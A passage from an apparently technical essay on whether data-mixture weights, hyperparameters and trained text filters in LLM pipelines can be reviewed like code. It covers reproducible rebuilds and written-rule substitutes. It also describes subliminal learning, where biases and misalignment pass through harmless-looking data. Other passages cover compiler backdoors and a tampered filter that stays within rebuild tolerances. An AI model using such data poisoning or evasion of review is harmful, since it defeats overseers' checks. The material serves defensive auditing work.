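Shares can also change without anyone reconsidering them. When a team adds a source, Chen and colleagues suggest keeping the old shares in the same proportion to each other and searching only for the new source's share. If the team in the example added an encyclopedia at 20%, web text would go from 65% to 52% and code from 35% to 28%. Every number in the file would be different, although the search had chosen only the encyclopedia's share. Over five rounds of changes to the sources, this shortcut achieved 95%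 of the improvement that full searches did, using 216 proxy runs instead of 832.

Some newer methods vary the mixture during training. *RegMix-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses the whole course of each proxy run to predict a different mixture for each stage. In one version, a program adjusts the shares during the final run based on the losses so far. A reviewer can read that program before the run but can't see the shares, which are only set as training proceeds.

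### Settings that depend on the rest of the pipeline

A setting can stop working when another component changes. *DataComp-LM* tested a higher learning rate with a lower weight decay (which pulls parameters towards zero during training), and this change had very different effects with and without the paper's fastText filter. The comparison used four models, each with about 7 billion parameters.

| Learning rate | Weight decay | fastText filter | MMLU | CORE |
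|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 0.33 | No | 25.4 | 38.3 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | No | 25.5 | 39.7 |
| 0.0003 | 0.33 | Yes | 29.2 | 41.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | Yes | 38.3 | 44.1 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects with four options per question, so guessing gives a score of 25%. The new settings raised the MMLU score by 9.1 points with the filter and by 0.1 without it. Part of this difference comes from the exam, because both models without the filter scored at the guessing level, where a model can improve without its score rising.

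The CORE scores are a fairer comparison because all four are well above guessing. The new settings added 1.4 points without the filter and 3.1 with it. The paper calls the gains from better data and better settings "orthogonal", meaning that each adds to the other. The gains do add up, but if they were fully independent, the filtered model with the new settings would have scored about 42.4 instead of 44.1. The difference might be chance, since the paper could not sufficiently explore how much results vary between random seeds.

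*DataComp-LM* tested the common practice of adding curated sources to web text, using shares borrowed from two teams that do this: 67% web text and 33% from Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, arXiv and GitHub. The curated sources raised CORE by 2.2 points when added to C4, an older web collection, and also helped with two other web collections, but they lowered CORE by 1.6 points when added to the paper's own filtered web text. A reviewer could read the list of shares in seconds without being able to tell that the mix would help one dataset and harm another.

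One possible explanation was that only the web text had been strictly filtered. The paper tested this by applying the same filter to four of the curated sources and adding each one separately. The CORE score still fell each time, by between 0.2 points (arXiv) and 1.7 points (GitHub). The result also depends on the choice of test, because CORE mostly measures language understanding and general knowledge. The paper still added code and mathematics for its largest model, to make it useful for those tasks.

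### Readable weights on opaque scores

In *Meta-rater*, Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2025) applied RegMix's approach to quality scores instead of sources. They gave every document 25 scores and ranked documents by a weighted sum. To find the weights, they drew random sets, trained a proxy model on each set's top-ranked documents, and fitted a formula to the losses. The result is a list of 25 weights, from 5.64% for educational value down to 0.05% for writing style.

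The list fits on half a page, but the 25 scores behind it would take more space. Eleven are simple measurements, such as the number of words. Three measure how closely a document's words resemble those in books, Wikipedia or mathematical text. The other eleven come from neural networks with between 110 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Running these networks took about 1.4 times as much computation as training the 1.3-billion-parameter language model that Zhuang and colleagues used as their main test, while finding the weights took less than 1% as much.

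Even the percentages are easy to misread, because a score with a small weight can still be useful on its own. Writing style has about a hundredth of the weight of educational value, but when Zhuang and colleagues selected documents by writing style alone, average accuracy rose from 43.8% to 45.8%. Selecting by educational value alone gave 46.2%. Writing style may have a small weight because other scores already favour much the same documents, so it adds little to the sum. The three resemblance scores certainly overlap, with correlations above 0.95, so a search could move weight from one to another and still select nearly the same documents.

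The weights improve the selection. Accuracy was 47.0% with them and 44.7% with a plain average of the 25 scores. When Zhuang and colleagues repeated the search with a proxy model of 46 million parameters instead of 18 million, 94.6% of the selected documents were the same. This is good evidence that the selection is stable, but a reviewer can't use it to predict which documents will be selected. Since a component includes any model it depends on, this one is opaque.

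### Arguments for each label

The case for calling mixture weights and hyperparameters code is that they are few, readable and easy to change. Their effect within their own step is also exact, so a share of 35% means that 35 of every 100 tokens come from that source. If an agent changes the share, the reviewer can see the old value and restore it with one edit. A retrained fastText file has none of these properties. Forbidding agents to change mixture weights and hyperparameters would also rule out much of the useful work in a training script.

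People who would call these values learned point out that nobody can say why the values work or when they will stop working. The team in the example knows that 35% code had the lowest predicted loss, but not why adding code helps up to that point and not beyond it. If an agent improved the filter but didn't change the learning rate, the learning rate might no longer suit the data, and the diff wouldn't show it.

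Knowing where a value came from does not settle this argument. Values that people chose are often no better explained than fitted ones, as with the curated shares that *DataComp-LM* borrowed, and the Pile's recommended shares did worse than the fitted ones. Choosing and fitting also overlap. A researcher who tries five learning rates and keeps the best has fitted a value to data, and an agent in autoresearch repeats that process all night. A strict reading of the criterion would put almost every tuned number in the same class as a file of 600 million parameters, while a loose one would exempt any number that somebody had typed.

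So the criterion can't determine whether a component is code. Recording the origin of each value is still useful, because the reviewer then knows what evidence should exist, such as a log if a search set the value.

Values like these fit better in the category of legible but unexplained, because a reviewer can predict what they do within their own step but nobody can give the reason for them. A team can let agents edit them as long as a reviewer sees evidence for the new value as well as the diff. The category covers only the numbers, so a topic classifier or quality model that supplies their inputs needs its own entry and stays opaque.

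### What would count as an explanation

Saying that a value scored best in the search describes how it was picked, but an explanation should also let a reviewer predict what will happen if the value or the conditions around it change.

The strongest kind of explanation for a hyperparameter's value is a scaling rule that predicts it in advance. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes the usual approach, in which a developer finds good settings for a small model and calculates the large model's settings from them. The best-known rule, maximal update parametrization, keeps the signals and updates in each layer at a similar size as the layers get wider. With the Adam optimizer, the learning rate for the inner layers is inversely proportional to their width, so 0.004 at a width of 512 becomes 0.001 at 2,048. The developer still has to find the initial 0.004 by search.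 According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), extensive experiments have confirmed that the rule works, though it is sensitive to some details of a model's architecture.

Rules for mixtures are less settled. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) finds that the best mixture changes with model size, and that larger models do best with more factual text and less mathematics and code. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) warns that very small proxy runs become inaccurate when a team also optimises for mathematics and code, because the models have not trained enough to show a difference.

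A sensitivity curve is more modest and often easier to get. It shows how the result changes as the value moves. *DataComp-LM* tried four learning rates for its 7-billion-parameter models, adjusting the weight decay to match:

| Learning rate | CORE |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 44.1 |
| 0.002 | 44.8 |
| 0.003 | 44.7 |
| 0.01 | 43.8 |

The paper uses a rate of 0.002, but the curve is so flat that 0.003 would have done as well. The exact value therefore needs no further justification, and a reviewer could quickly approve a change from one to the other. A change to 0.0003 would need a strong argument, because the filtered data scored only 41.0 at that rate in the earlier comparison.

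Testing at a second scale matters most for values that agents find, because agents usually work with short, cheap runs. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, let one agent design an image classifier over about ten weeks and a hundred experiments. It tuned a model of 5.8 million parameters on pictures in 10 classes, then moved to 22 million parameters and 100 classes. Three of its decisions turned out to be wrong at the larger scale:

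| Decision | Effect on accuracy, small model | Effect on accuracy, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Blend pairs of training pictures | −0.68 points | +0.77 points |
| Soften the correct answers | −0.13 points | +0.30 points |
| Stop skipping layers at random | +0.46 points | −0.60 points |

The agent carried its old settings over without comment and rechecked them only after a person told it to. Safdar and Saadeldin changed the dataset and the model size together, so either change could explain the reversals, and the smallest effects may be noise. Even so, they sensibly recommend recording the conditions under which each setting worked and retesting the most important settings when those conditions change.

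*Auto-Research Arena* (2026) reports more encouraging results from taking programs that agents had found with 10-minute training runs and retraining them for an hour. After 30 minutes, one program reached a score that the reference program took about 46 minutes to match. The paper describes the transfer as "substantial but not indefinite". These programs combined new settings with other code changes, so the result doesn't show how well the settings alone would transfer.

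An agent's own explanation of its choice is not enough to make the choice reviewable. *AutoLLMResearch* (2026) trains agents to apply lessons from low-compute experiments to high-compute ones. Before this training, an agent justified its choice with vague references to "previous top configs" and did not analyse the earlier experiments.

For a value that came from a search, a reviewer should ask for:

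- the range of values tried, the score used to compare them, and every run, including the failures;
- the size of the model and the length of training in those runs;
- the versions of the filter, the tokenizer and the data at the time;
- results for at least one higher and one lower value, with repeats to show how much chance matters;
- a test at a second scale, or a rule that predicts the value there.

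If nobody kept these records, the team can rebuild some of them quickly. Autoresearch has 14 settings, and 13 are numbers. Trying two other values for each numeric setting would take 26 runs, or a little over two hours.

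## Rebuilding a trained component from reviewed source and data

People can also check a trained file by rerunning its training. Suppose reviewers have read the script that trained DataComp-LM's fastText filter and approved the 400,000 training examples. Someone outside the team then runs the script on the same examples and gets exactly the same 2.39 GB file. The file would then count as code under the reproducibility criterion. The argument is that hardly anyone reads the machine code of a compiled program, because people review the source and check that the program came from it. A trained file that passes the same check should be treated the same way.

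Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, makes a similar case for AI models in general. Nobody can audit a trillion-parameter model by reading it, so Hatta concludes that the only audit left is a procedural one, checking that the claimed inputs produce the claimed output. Hatta's main concern is users' freedom. Licences that require developers to share source code protect users only if that source produces the program, and no current definition of open AI guarantees this for a model.

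### The precedent in compiled software

Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies of the result. Developers want reproducible builds because reviewing the source doesn't protect against tampering with the machine that compiles it.

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described a compiler that added a back door whenever it compiled the login program. When it compiled a clean copy of its own source, it inserted its malicious code into the new compiler, which then behaved the same way. A reviewer could read the source of both programs and find nothing wrong.

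Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC)* proposes compiling the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then using the result to compile the same source again. If the build is reproducible and the source accurately represents the suspect executable, the second result is identical to that executable. Malicious code hidden in the executable would show up as a difference, unless the unrelated compiler contained it too.

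People review the training script and data, but they use the file that training produces. An intruder could add examples on the training server, or replace the finished file, without changing the script or data that reviewers approved. An independent rebuild would expose either change, but only if rebuilds that nobody has tampered with produce identical files.

### Why two training runs give different files

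Computers usually store the numbers in a model with limited precision and round after each calculation, so the order of an addition can change the total. Warden, in *Why is it so difficult to retrain neural networks*, gives an example with three numbers in the common 32-bit format:

(0.00000005 + 0.00000005) + 1 = 1.00000012

0.00000005 + (0.00000005 + 1) = 1

The smallest number above 1 that this format can store is about 1.00000012. Adding 0.00000005 to 1 gives a result less than halfway to that number, so it rounds back to 1, and the same happens when the other small number is added. If the two small numbers are added together first, their sum is large enough that adding it to 1 gives about 1.00000012.

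Training involves an enormous number of such additions. To save time, a program divides them among many processor cores, which finish in an order that depends on what else the machine is doing. Two runs on the same computer can therefore add the same numbers in different orders.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists several further differences that come from using a different computer. Some hardware calculates a × b + c in one operation and rounds once, while other hardware rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition. Apple's graphics chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, but NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same random seed, the number that starts a random sequence, produces different sequences on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA chip and an Apple chip. Changing the number of machines usually changes the order of the training data too.

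These differences start in the last digit but can grow. According to *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), Summers and Dinneen found that changing a single bit in a network's starting parameters led to a vastly different final model. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) adds that a retrained model can get individual examples wrong that the earlier one got right.

fastText speeds up training by letting several threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time, update the same table of vectors without waiting for each other. According to its FAQ, this makes results vary slightly from run to run, and the FAQ recommends a single thread for anyone who needs identical results. Training is slower that way but still quick enough for most teams. An exact match on another type of processor is less certain, because the compiled program may round differently there.

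### Exact and functional rebuilds

Two people can check bitwise reproducibility in seconds by comparing hashes of their files. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a computation can repeat perfectly on one machine and still give a different result elsewhere, so running it twice on the same machine isn't enough.

Functional reproducibility requires only that a rebuilt component make the same decisions as the original, within a stated tolerance. Thorsten Glaser's *Counter-Proposal*, part of Debian's dispute over the source code of models, takes this approach. It would admit a model to the main archive if a separate rebuild produced an "effectively identical" model, even if the two were not bitwise equal. Glaser compares such models to compiled C programs whose files differ only in details such as a timestamp, the order of their parts or how a machine instruction is encoded. Experts in the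 field would decide whether the model's function had changed.

The comparison makes trained files seem more interchangeable than they are. An expert can show that two encodings of an instruction always do the same thing, but two fastText files from different runs will give different results for some documents, and no expert can tell how many by looking at the numbers. "Effectively identical" and the Open Source Initiative's "substantially equivalent" therefore both need a test and a limit on how much the results may differ.

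Suppose that a team runs the original filter and a rebuild on the same million documents, and that each keeps its own highest-scoring 10%. The results, with invented numbers, are:

| | Rebuild keeps | Rebuild drops |
|---|---|---|
| Original keeps | 98,500 | 1,500 |
| Original drops | 1,500 | 898,500 |

The two files differ on 3,000 documents, or 0.3% of the decisions. Two filters that each kept a random 10% would differ on 18%, so the rebuild is clearly a close copy. But most of the matching decisions are for documents that both filters drop. The rebuild drops 1.5% of the documents that the original keeps, which is the more informative figure for someone training on them. In a collection the size of ClimbMix, with 553 million documents, a 0.3% difference would affect about 1.7 million.

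To decide whether 0.3% is acceptable, the team needs to know how much untampered rebuilds differ. It could train the filter five times and compare the ten possible pairs. If the filters in each pair disagree on between 0.25% and 0.35% of documents, a tolerance of 0.4% would allow for ordinary variation, and this rebuild would pass. The team has to set the tolerance before it sees the rebuild's result, or it will be tempted to choose one that the rebuild meets.

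A rebuilt file can still pass after a small, deliberate change. Suppose that 400 of the million documents concern one subject, and that the original keeps 40 of them. Somebody replaces the rebuilt file with one that makes the same decisions but drops all 40. The total rises from 3,000 disagreements to at most 3,040, far below the limit of 4,000. The team would notice only if it also counted disagreements by subject, since ordinary variation would change the decision on only one or two of the 400 documents. It should also check how far scores moved, because disagreements with an unaltered rebuild should mainly involve documents near the threshold. A bitwise comparison would detect the replacement without anyone having to guess the subject, so it is the better test wherever it is practical.

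Companies already accept functional agreement for much larger models. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), which describes how Meta added AMD chips to its NVIDIA fleet, reports that training losses were within 0.3% of each other for tens of models trained on both kinds of chip. Because loss is averaged over a lot of text, two models with losses this close can still answer many individual questions differently.

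### What exact rebuilds cost

Repeating a training run exactly used to be very slow. In the guide that Warden cites, making one run reproducible lengthened it from 28 minutes to 105. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that deterministic training, in which repeated runs give identical results, is becoming standard in industry. Engineers usually use it for debugging, because it lets them replay a run that went wrong.

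*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes one way to make training give the same result each time. Normally, many groups of cores add their results to a shared total as soon as they finish, so the order of addition can vary between runs and change the total. DeepSeek gives each group its own total and then combines the totals in a fixed order, with what it calls "minimal performance overhead". Most methods of this kind give the same result only on the same type of hardware.

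*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) removed the dependence on the order of addition for models trained with 4-bit numbers. A 4-bit number can take so few values that a 32-bit total can often hold the exact sum, and when nothing is rounded, the order doesn't matter. The software checks which sums were certain to be exact and recalculates the others by a slower method. In tests of 200 training steps, an 8-billion-parameter model came out identical on AMD and NVIDIA chips.

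Donaghy and colleagues went furthest with OPEN-1B, a model of 1.6 billion parameters trained on 400 billion tokens. They fixed the order of every addition and every document, and published the data, the code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for each step. Training took 29.5 days on 48 GPUs, so few people could repeat the whole run. But anyone can replay one step on an ordinary computer and compare its hash with the published one, and many volunteers together could cover all the steps.

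| Method | Where results are identical | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core, NVIDIA's training software, as listed by Rhyner and colleagues | Repeated runs on one set-up | 2% more time |
| FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode, as measured by Qiang and colleagues | Repeated runs on one set-up | Up to 37.9% lower speed in one part of training |
| CertiSum | Different numbers of chips, and AMD and NVIDIA | 11.8–60.5% more time for larger inputs |
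| OPEN-1B | NVIDIA chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors | About five times the cost of optimised training |

Qiang and colleagues recovered some of the lost speed in FlashAttention-3 by rescheduling the work, which made that part of training up to 1.28 times as fast. The table leaves out another drawback of the OPEN-1B method. Because of the expense, Donaghy and colleagues trained on a tenth as much text as Ai2 used for a model of similar size, and OPEN-1B does worse on benchmarks.

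The step-by-step audit works only if people replay the steps. OPEN-1B's training comes to roughly 85,000 steps at its main batch size. If volunteers replayed a random 1% of them, a single altered step would have a 99% chance of escaping notice.

One thread on one type of processor should be enough to rebuild a text filter. A tokenizer is easier to rebuild because its list of tokens comes largely from counting, which avoids most rounding problems. A team that relies on another company's hosted model can't rebuild that model at all.

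### What a matching file proves

If an independent rebuild gives an identical file, a reviewer knows that this program and this data produce it, and that nobody swapped the file afterwards or slipped in undisclosed examples. Neither reading the script nor testing the filter would establish this. A rebuild on unrelated hardware and software is even better, for the same reason that Wheeler uses an unrelated compiler.

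But the reviewer still doesn't know what the filter will do with the next document. For a compiled program, the reviewer could work this out from the source. The C standard defines what code for "if the word count is below 50, drop the document" means, and a correct compiler has to preserve that meaning. A training example has no such fixed meaning. Labelling a Reddit post as good doesn't determine what score any other page will get, because the effect depends on the other 399,999 examples, the learning rate and the number of passes. Creel distinguishes knowing the algorithm that does the learning from knowing the one that learning produces.

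An auditor can be certain which documents a model was trained on, but not what the model learned from them. Donaghy and colleagues accept that an audit doesn't remove biases from a model, but they go too far when they write that it lets an auditor be "absolutely certain which biases may be present".

Reproducibility and predictability are different properties, even in ordinary programs. A hash function returns the same value for the same page on every computer, yet nobody can guess that value without running the function. The 13-line program from *AutoData*, by contrast, picks a third of its documents at random, and without a recorded seed it would pick different ones each time. Anyone can still say exactly what that part of the program does and why a rebuild would give a different list.

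An exact rebuild therefore doesn't show that a component is reviewable code. A fastText filter can be rebuilt exactly and still be opaque, because a reviewer can't work out its behaviour from the source and training data. The comparison with compiling does hold for a file whose behaviour a reviewer can work out from its source. If a program packs a readable blocklist into a binary index for speed, a reviewer can check the list, confirm that a rebuild gives the same index, and treat the index as code.

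### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Experimental evidence also suggests that people can review training data and miss what a model will learn from it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 as subliminal learning. They told a language model, the teacher, to love owls, then asked it to continue lists of random-looking numbers and discarded any answer that contained anything else. When they trained a copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining numbers, it often named the owl as its favourite animal.

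A reviewer reading the data would have seen only lists of numbers such as "654, 823, 571", and the training program was ordinary. Repeating the training exactly would have produced an identical student with the same preference for owls.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) doubted that the effect mattered much. LoRA reduces the resources needed to train a model by freezing its parameters and fitting a small add-on called an adapter. They found that the preference passed to the student only with adapters of certain sizes, and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also tended to disappear if the student's general instructions during testing differed from those used in training.

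*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison but searched for the best learning rate at each adapter size. Smaller adapters produced a stronger effect. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with the smallest adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, against 3% for a student with all its weights trained. Full training also produced the preference, but only with far more data. The effect therefore isn't limited to LoRA, although it depends heavily on how the student is trained.

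Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a teacher model's preference may pass to a student through how often certain numbers appear in the teacher's lists. They counted how often each number came first in those lists, then filled new lists with numbers drawn at random in the same proportions. The new lists kept 40–92% of the effect in one family of small models, but only 5–36% in another. No individual list contained the preference, so a reviewer could have read every list without finding it.

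A preference also passed between models that differed in both their starting parameters and the order of their training data, but much more weakly. When the teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, and the typical increase was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both ways, 19% of students did, and the typical increase was under one point.

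Skills can be passed on in this way, as preferences can. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, collected its answers to 11,000 unrelated requests and removed any that mentioned letters or spelling. Students trained on the remaining answers improved at counting letters from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%, while students trained on the original model's answers to the same requests did not improve. In another experiment, a student replied in French to 23.5% of prompts that contained a woman's name and to none that contained a man's. Its training data consisted of number lists and the teacher's probabilities for alternative numbers, which nobody would see by reading the lists. The students always did worse than their teachers.

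A model doesn't even have to write the data. Feng and colleagues also studied a selection method that starts from an existing collection of paired answers, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair, it compares how strongly a teacher favours the preferred answer with and without an instruction such as "You love owls":

w = log(odds with the instruction) − log(odds without it)

The odds are the teacher's probability of writing the preferred answer divided by its probability of writing the rejected one. If they are 2 to 1 without the instruction and 6 to 1 with it, w is log(6/2), or about 1.1. The method keeps the pairs with the highest w. Students trained on these pairs can acquire the teacher's bias even if every answer passed a careful human review before the selection. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that pairs selected this way made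 five models, four of them unrelated to the teacher, more sycophantic or more misaligned.

A pipeline's filters do something similar, since they select from existing text. But the experiments don't show that a fastText filter would pick up hidden preferences from its training examples. The students were language models that had already learned about owls and cats, while a fastText classifier starts without that knowledge. The evidence applies most directly to judges and quality models that developers train from existing language models, especially when the training text comes from a related model.

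In a variant where teacher models answered ordinary questions, later researchers found that people and AI judges could often spot traces of the preference by reading the supposedly clean data. The method in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* can also recover a description of the hidden trait, so a team could add such a test to its review.

People can also tamper with training data, and if the published set includes the altered examples, an exact rebuild will reproduce the damage.

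### Few people read machine code either

A defender of the proposal could answer that this standard is unfair. Few people read a compiled program or all of its source, and everyone relies on software that behaves in ways its authors didn't foresee. If a reviewed source and a matching rebuild are good enough for a web browser, they should be good enough for a filter.

Nobody needs to read the trained file itself, just as a reviewer of ordinary software reads the source rather than the machine code. Training data is the right place to look for a filter's origin, but it doesn't let a reviewer work out the filter's decisions as source code does. If a program wrongly drops a page, a programmer can trace the decision to a line, change that line and predict the effect. A fastText filter's mistake may not be traceable to any one example, because thousands of examples each moved the score a little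 and removing any one of them would probably make no difference.

Exact rebuilds make experiments on the data much more informative. Suppose an agent replaces 20 of the examples and the retrained filter changes 3,200 decisions in a million. If rebuilds from unchanged data already differ by about 3,000 decisions, the team can't tell whether the new examples had any effect. But when rebuilds are bitwise reproducible, all 3,200 changes result from the replacement, and the team can read the affected documents to see what they have in common. Some of the changes will still come from rounding differences that the new examples set off, so a pattern across the documents matters more than any single change.

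### How much data a person can review

The proposal also depends on someone reviewing the training data. At one minute per example, one person would need about 6,700 hours, or more than three working years, to read the 400,000 examples used to train DataComp-LM's filter. Reading OPEN-1B's 400 billion tokens, perhaps 300 billion words, at 250 words a minute would take one person about 10,000 working years.

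In practice, people review a sample. If a reviewer reads 3,000 random examples and finds nothing wrong, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of the examples are bad. In a set of 400,000, up to about 400 bad examples could still remain. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer would recognise a bad example by reading it, and the number lists show that this can't be taken for granted.

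A team can use programs to search the examples that no person has read, for instance for duplicates or particular subjects, or have a language model read all the data. Anyone who relies on a language model's review is also relying on that model. An inventory entry should therefore describe how the data was reviewed, for example "one person read 3,000 of 400,000 examples, chosen at random, and a script checked all 400,000 for duplicates", and should give the result of the rebuild separately.

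## Replacing a learned component with a written rule

Under the last criterion, ease of replacement, a component counts as code if a hand-written rule could do its job with little loss. The argument for this criterion is that a team can find out how much it needs a trained filter even if it can't predict what the filter will do. If a few written rules would produce almost as good a dataset, the team could switch the filter off, so it matters less that nobody understands it.

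The argument is somewhat persuasive, because a tested substitute lets a team drop a filter as soon as it malfunctions. Otherwise the team may be tempted to keep a suspect filter running.

### What can take a component's place

What a successful swap proves depends on the replacement:

- **A hand-written rule.** The team can delete the trained file, and reviewers have a rule to read instead.
- **A simpler learned model**, such as fastText in place of a neural network. The pipeline didn't need the larger model, but it still contains a file whose decisions nobody can predict.
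- **A freshly trained copy.** The pipeline doesn't depend on one particular file, which helps if somebody has tampered with that file. The copy is just as opaque and has learned from the same examples, including any bad ones.

Segerie and Gédéon tested their system with a fresh copy by swapping one petal network for another. The test showed that the rest of the system could work with either network, but it didn't show that a person could read either one.

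### Running the test

To test a text filter, a team can:

1. remove the filter and put the best written substitute in its place, set to keep the same amount of text;
2. train models on both datasets at the largest scale it can afford, with several random seeds;
3. compare the scores with a loss that it agreed beforehand to accept;
4. read a sample of the documents on which the filter and the rule disagree.

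The scores have to reflect the component's purpose. Removing Olmo 3's filter for private information might leave every benchmark score unchanged even if the model learned people's bank details.

Any learned component will look indispensable if the written rule that replaces it is poor, and standard rules are often poor. One common rule drops pages whose ratio of alphabetic characters is below 0.8, which removes many scientific pages. *CuraWeb* (2026), a paper on filtering web text, lowered the limit to 0.26 and discarded five other rules. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, standard rules would have removed 80–88% of the technical web text that Reflection selected, or about 1.8 trillion tokens. Reflection wrote separate rules for each field and used no quality classifier for mathematical pages, although a trained classifier had first identified those pages.

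In *DataComp-LM*, one training run takes 26 H100 hours for a model with 412 million parameters, 240 hours for 1.4 billion and 3,700 hours for 6.9 billion. Comparing two filters at the middle size, with three seeds each, would therefore take 1,440 H100 hours. Scores at the two smaller sizes predicted those at the largest fairly well, with correlations of 0.885 and 0.919 across ten datasets.

That agreement may not extend to much larger models. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on 670 million tokens of web text and on five filtered versions of it, including one from the full DataComp-LM pipeline. Small models did better with filtering, but models of at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered text if they trained for long enough. For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, the researchers project that reaching that point would take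 about 10³⁰ operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs. A filter's measured value therefore applies to one model size and training budget, and the team should record both.

Reading the documents on which a classifier and a rule disagree can reveal patterns that don't show up in an average score. Suppose each keeps 100,000 of a million documents, and they agree on 40,000. The rule then keeps 60,000 documents that the classifier drops. If 600 of these concern one subject that the classifier excludes, a reviewer who reads 300 of the 60,000 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one. Sampling at random from the whole million, the reviewer would have to read about 5,000 for the same chance.

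Filters with the same job can still disagree widely. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared the pages that DataComp-LM's classifier rated highly with those chosen by FineWeb-Edu's, which selects educational text. The two sets shared only 368 of their top 1,000 websites. To see what the educational classifier changed, *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) grouped by topic 50,000 documents from before filtering and 50,000 from after it. The classifier favoured education and history and cut back business, law and entertainment.

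### What DataComp-LM's filter was worth

*DataComp-LM* compared seven ways of selecting documents, using models of 1.4 billion parameters. All seven started from text that had already passed a set of written rules.

| Filter added to the written rules | CORE score |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5 |
| PageRank, which ranks pages by the links to them | 26.1 |
| Removal of documents with similar embeddings | 27.1 |
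| Linear classifier on embeddings | 27.2 |
| Language model prompted to say whether a document is useful | 28.6 |
| Perplexity, or how hard a small language model finds the text to predict | 29.0 |
| Average confidence of the same small model | 29.2 |
| fastText | 30.2 |

Using the fastText filter instead of written rules therefore raised the score by 2.7 points in this test and by 0.8 points on the broader set of 53 tasks. Differences of a few tenths may be due to chance.

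With larger models, a gap of 2.7 points separated the best of four public datasets from the worst, so few developers would willingly accept a loss of that size. But the figure is the loss from removing the filter, and better rules might recover some of it. PageRank is the only substitute in the table that uses no trained model, and it did worse than using no substitute.

### Swapping one learned model for another

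In the same table, fastText beat several methods that use far more elaborate models. Marin, an open project that develops language models, got the opposite result in *Fasttext vs BERT*. It trained both classifiers to prefer text like the questions in MMLU, then trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on the web pages each one ranked highest. Keeping the top 20% by BERT's scores gave the best results overall. On Paloma, a set of texts from many sources, BERT's selection beat fastText's by about 0.015 bits per byte. The project concluded that it had no real reason to use fastText, since it had enough compute to run BERT on all the web pages.

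Other teams have less computing power available. *MiniCPM4* (2025) estimates that a classifier built on a language model would need about 6,000 GPU hours to process 15 trillion tokens, while fastText could finish in under 1,000 hours on a server with 80 CPUs.

Reflection's results suggest that the training labels can matter more than the type of model. Reflection measured how often a classifier scores a page that a judge model would keep above one that the judge would drop. Guessing would give 50%. DataComp-LM's fastText filter reached 60%, a fastText filter trained on Reflection's labels reached 85%, and Reflection's in-house classifier, trained on the same labels, reached 95%. Changing the labels accounts for about 25 points of the 35-point improvement. This comparison favours the two classifiers trained on the judge's labels, but Reflection's classifier also led to more efficient training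 than DataComp-LM's did.

None of these swaps gives a reviewer a rule to read, so an opaque file stays in the pipeline.

### Attempts at readable substitutes

Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, came closer to a written rule. They replaced a perplexity filter with two statistics that need only a table of token frequencies. If p(x) is the share of all tokens in the collection that are x, the statistics for a document are:

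μ = average of log p(x)

σ = standard deviation of p(x)

The filter discards documents whose mean log word frequency (μ) or standard deviation of word frequency (σ) is far from the median. Suppose that common words such as "the" each have a frequency of 0.01 and nouns each have a frequency of 0.0001. With base-10 logarithms, a text with equal numbers of both has a μ of −3 and a σ of about 0.005. A bare list of nouns has a μ of −4 and a σ of 0, so it stands out on both measures.

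Seo and colleagues used each method to select half of a 6-billion-token collection, then trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the selections. On a scale where guessing scores zero, the frequency filter averaged 9.2 over 20 benchmarks, perplexity 8.2, fastText 7.1 and random selection 5.8. The frequency filter took 15 minutes, while perplexity filtering took 216 GPU hours. All the scores are low, and perplexity beat fastText here but lost to it in *DataComp-LM*, so a team can't assume that either ranking holds for its own data. Still, this is good evidence that simple counts can replace a neural network in some filters.

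When filtering by μ and filtering by perplexity each removed 10% of the documents, only about half of their removals overlapped. Perplexity caught text that looked grammatical but meant nothing, while the frequency statistics caught pages of line breaks, foreign text and lists of nouns. The frequencies come from data, but a reviewer can check any of them by counting.

Language models can also write the rules. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, show a model up to 100 labelled examples and ask for one rule as a short program. Their software scores the rule on all the training data, gives more weight to the examples that the rules so far get wrong, and asks for another. Apart from a small correction, each rule's weight is:

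α = ½ log(p / q)

Here p is the total weight of the positive examples that the rule matches, and q is the total weight of the negative examples it matches. A spam rule with p = 0.09 and q = 0.01 gets a weight of about 1.1. The program classifies a message without running a language model. It adds the weights of the matching rules to a default value, which is usually negative, and labels the message as spam if the sum is positive.

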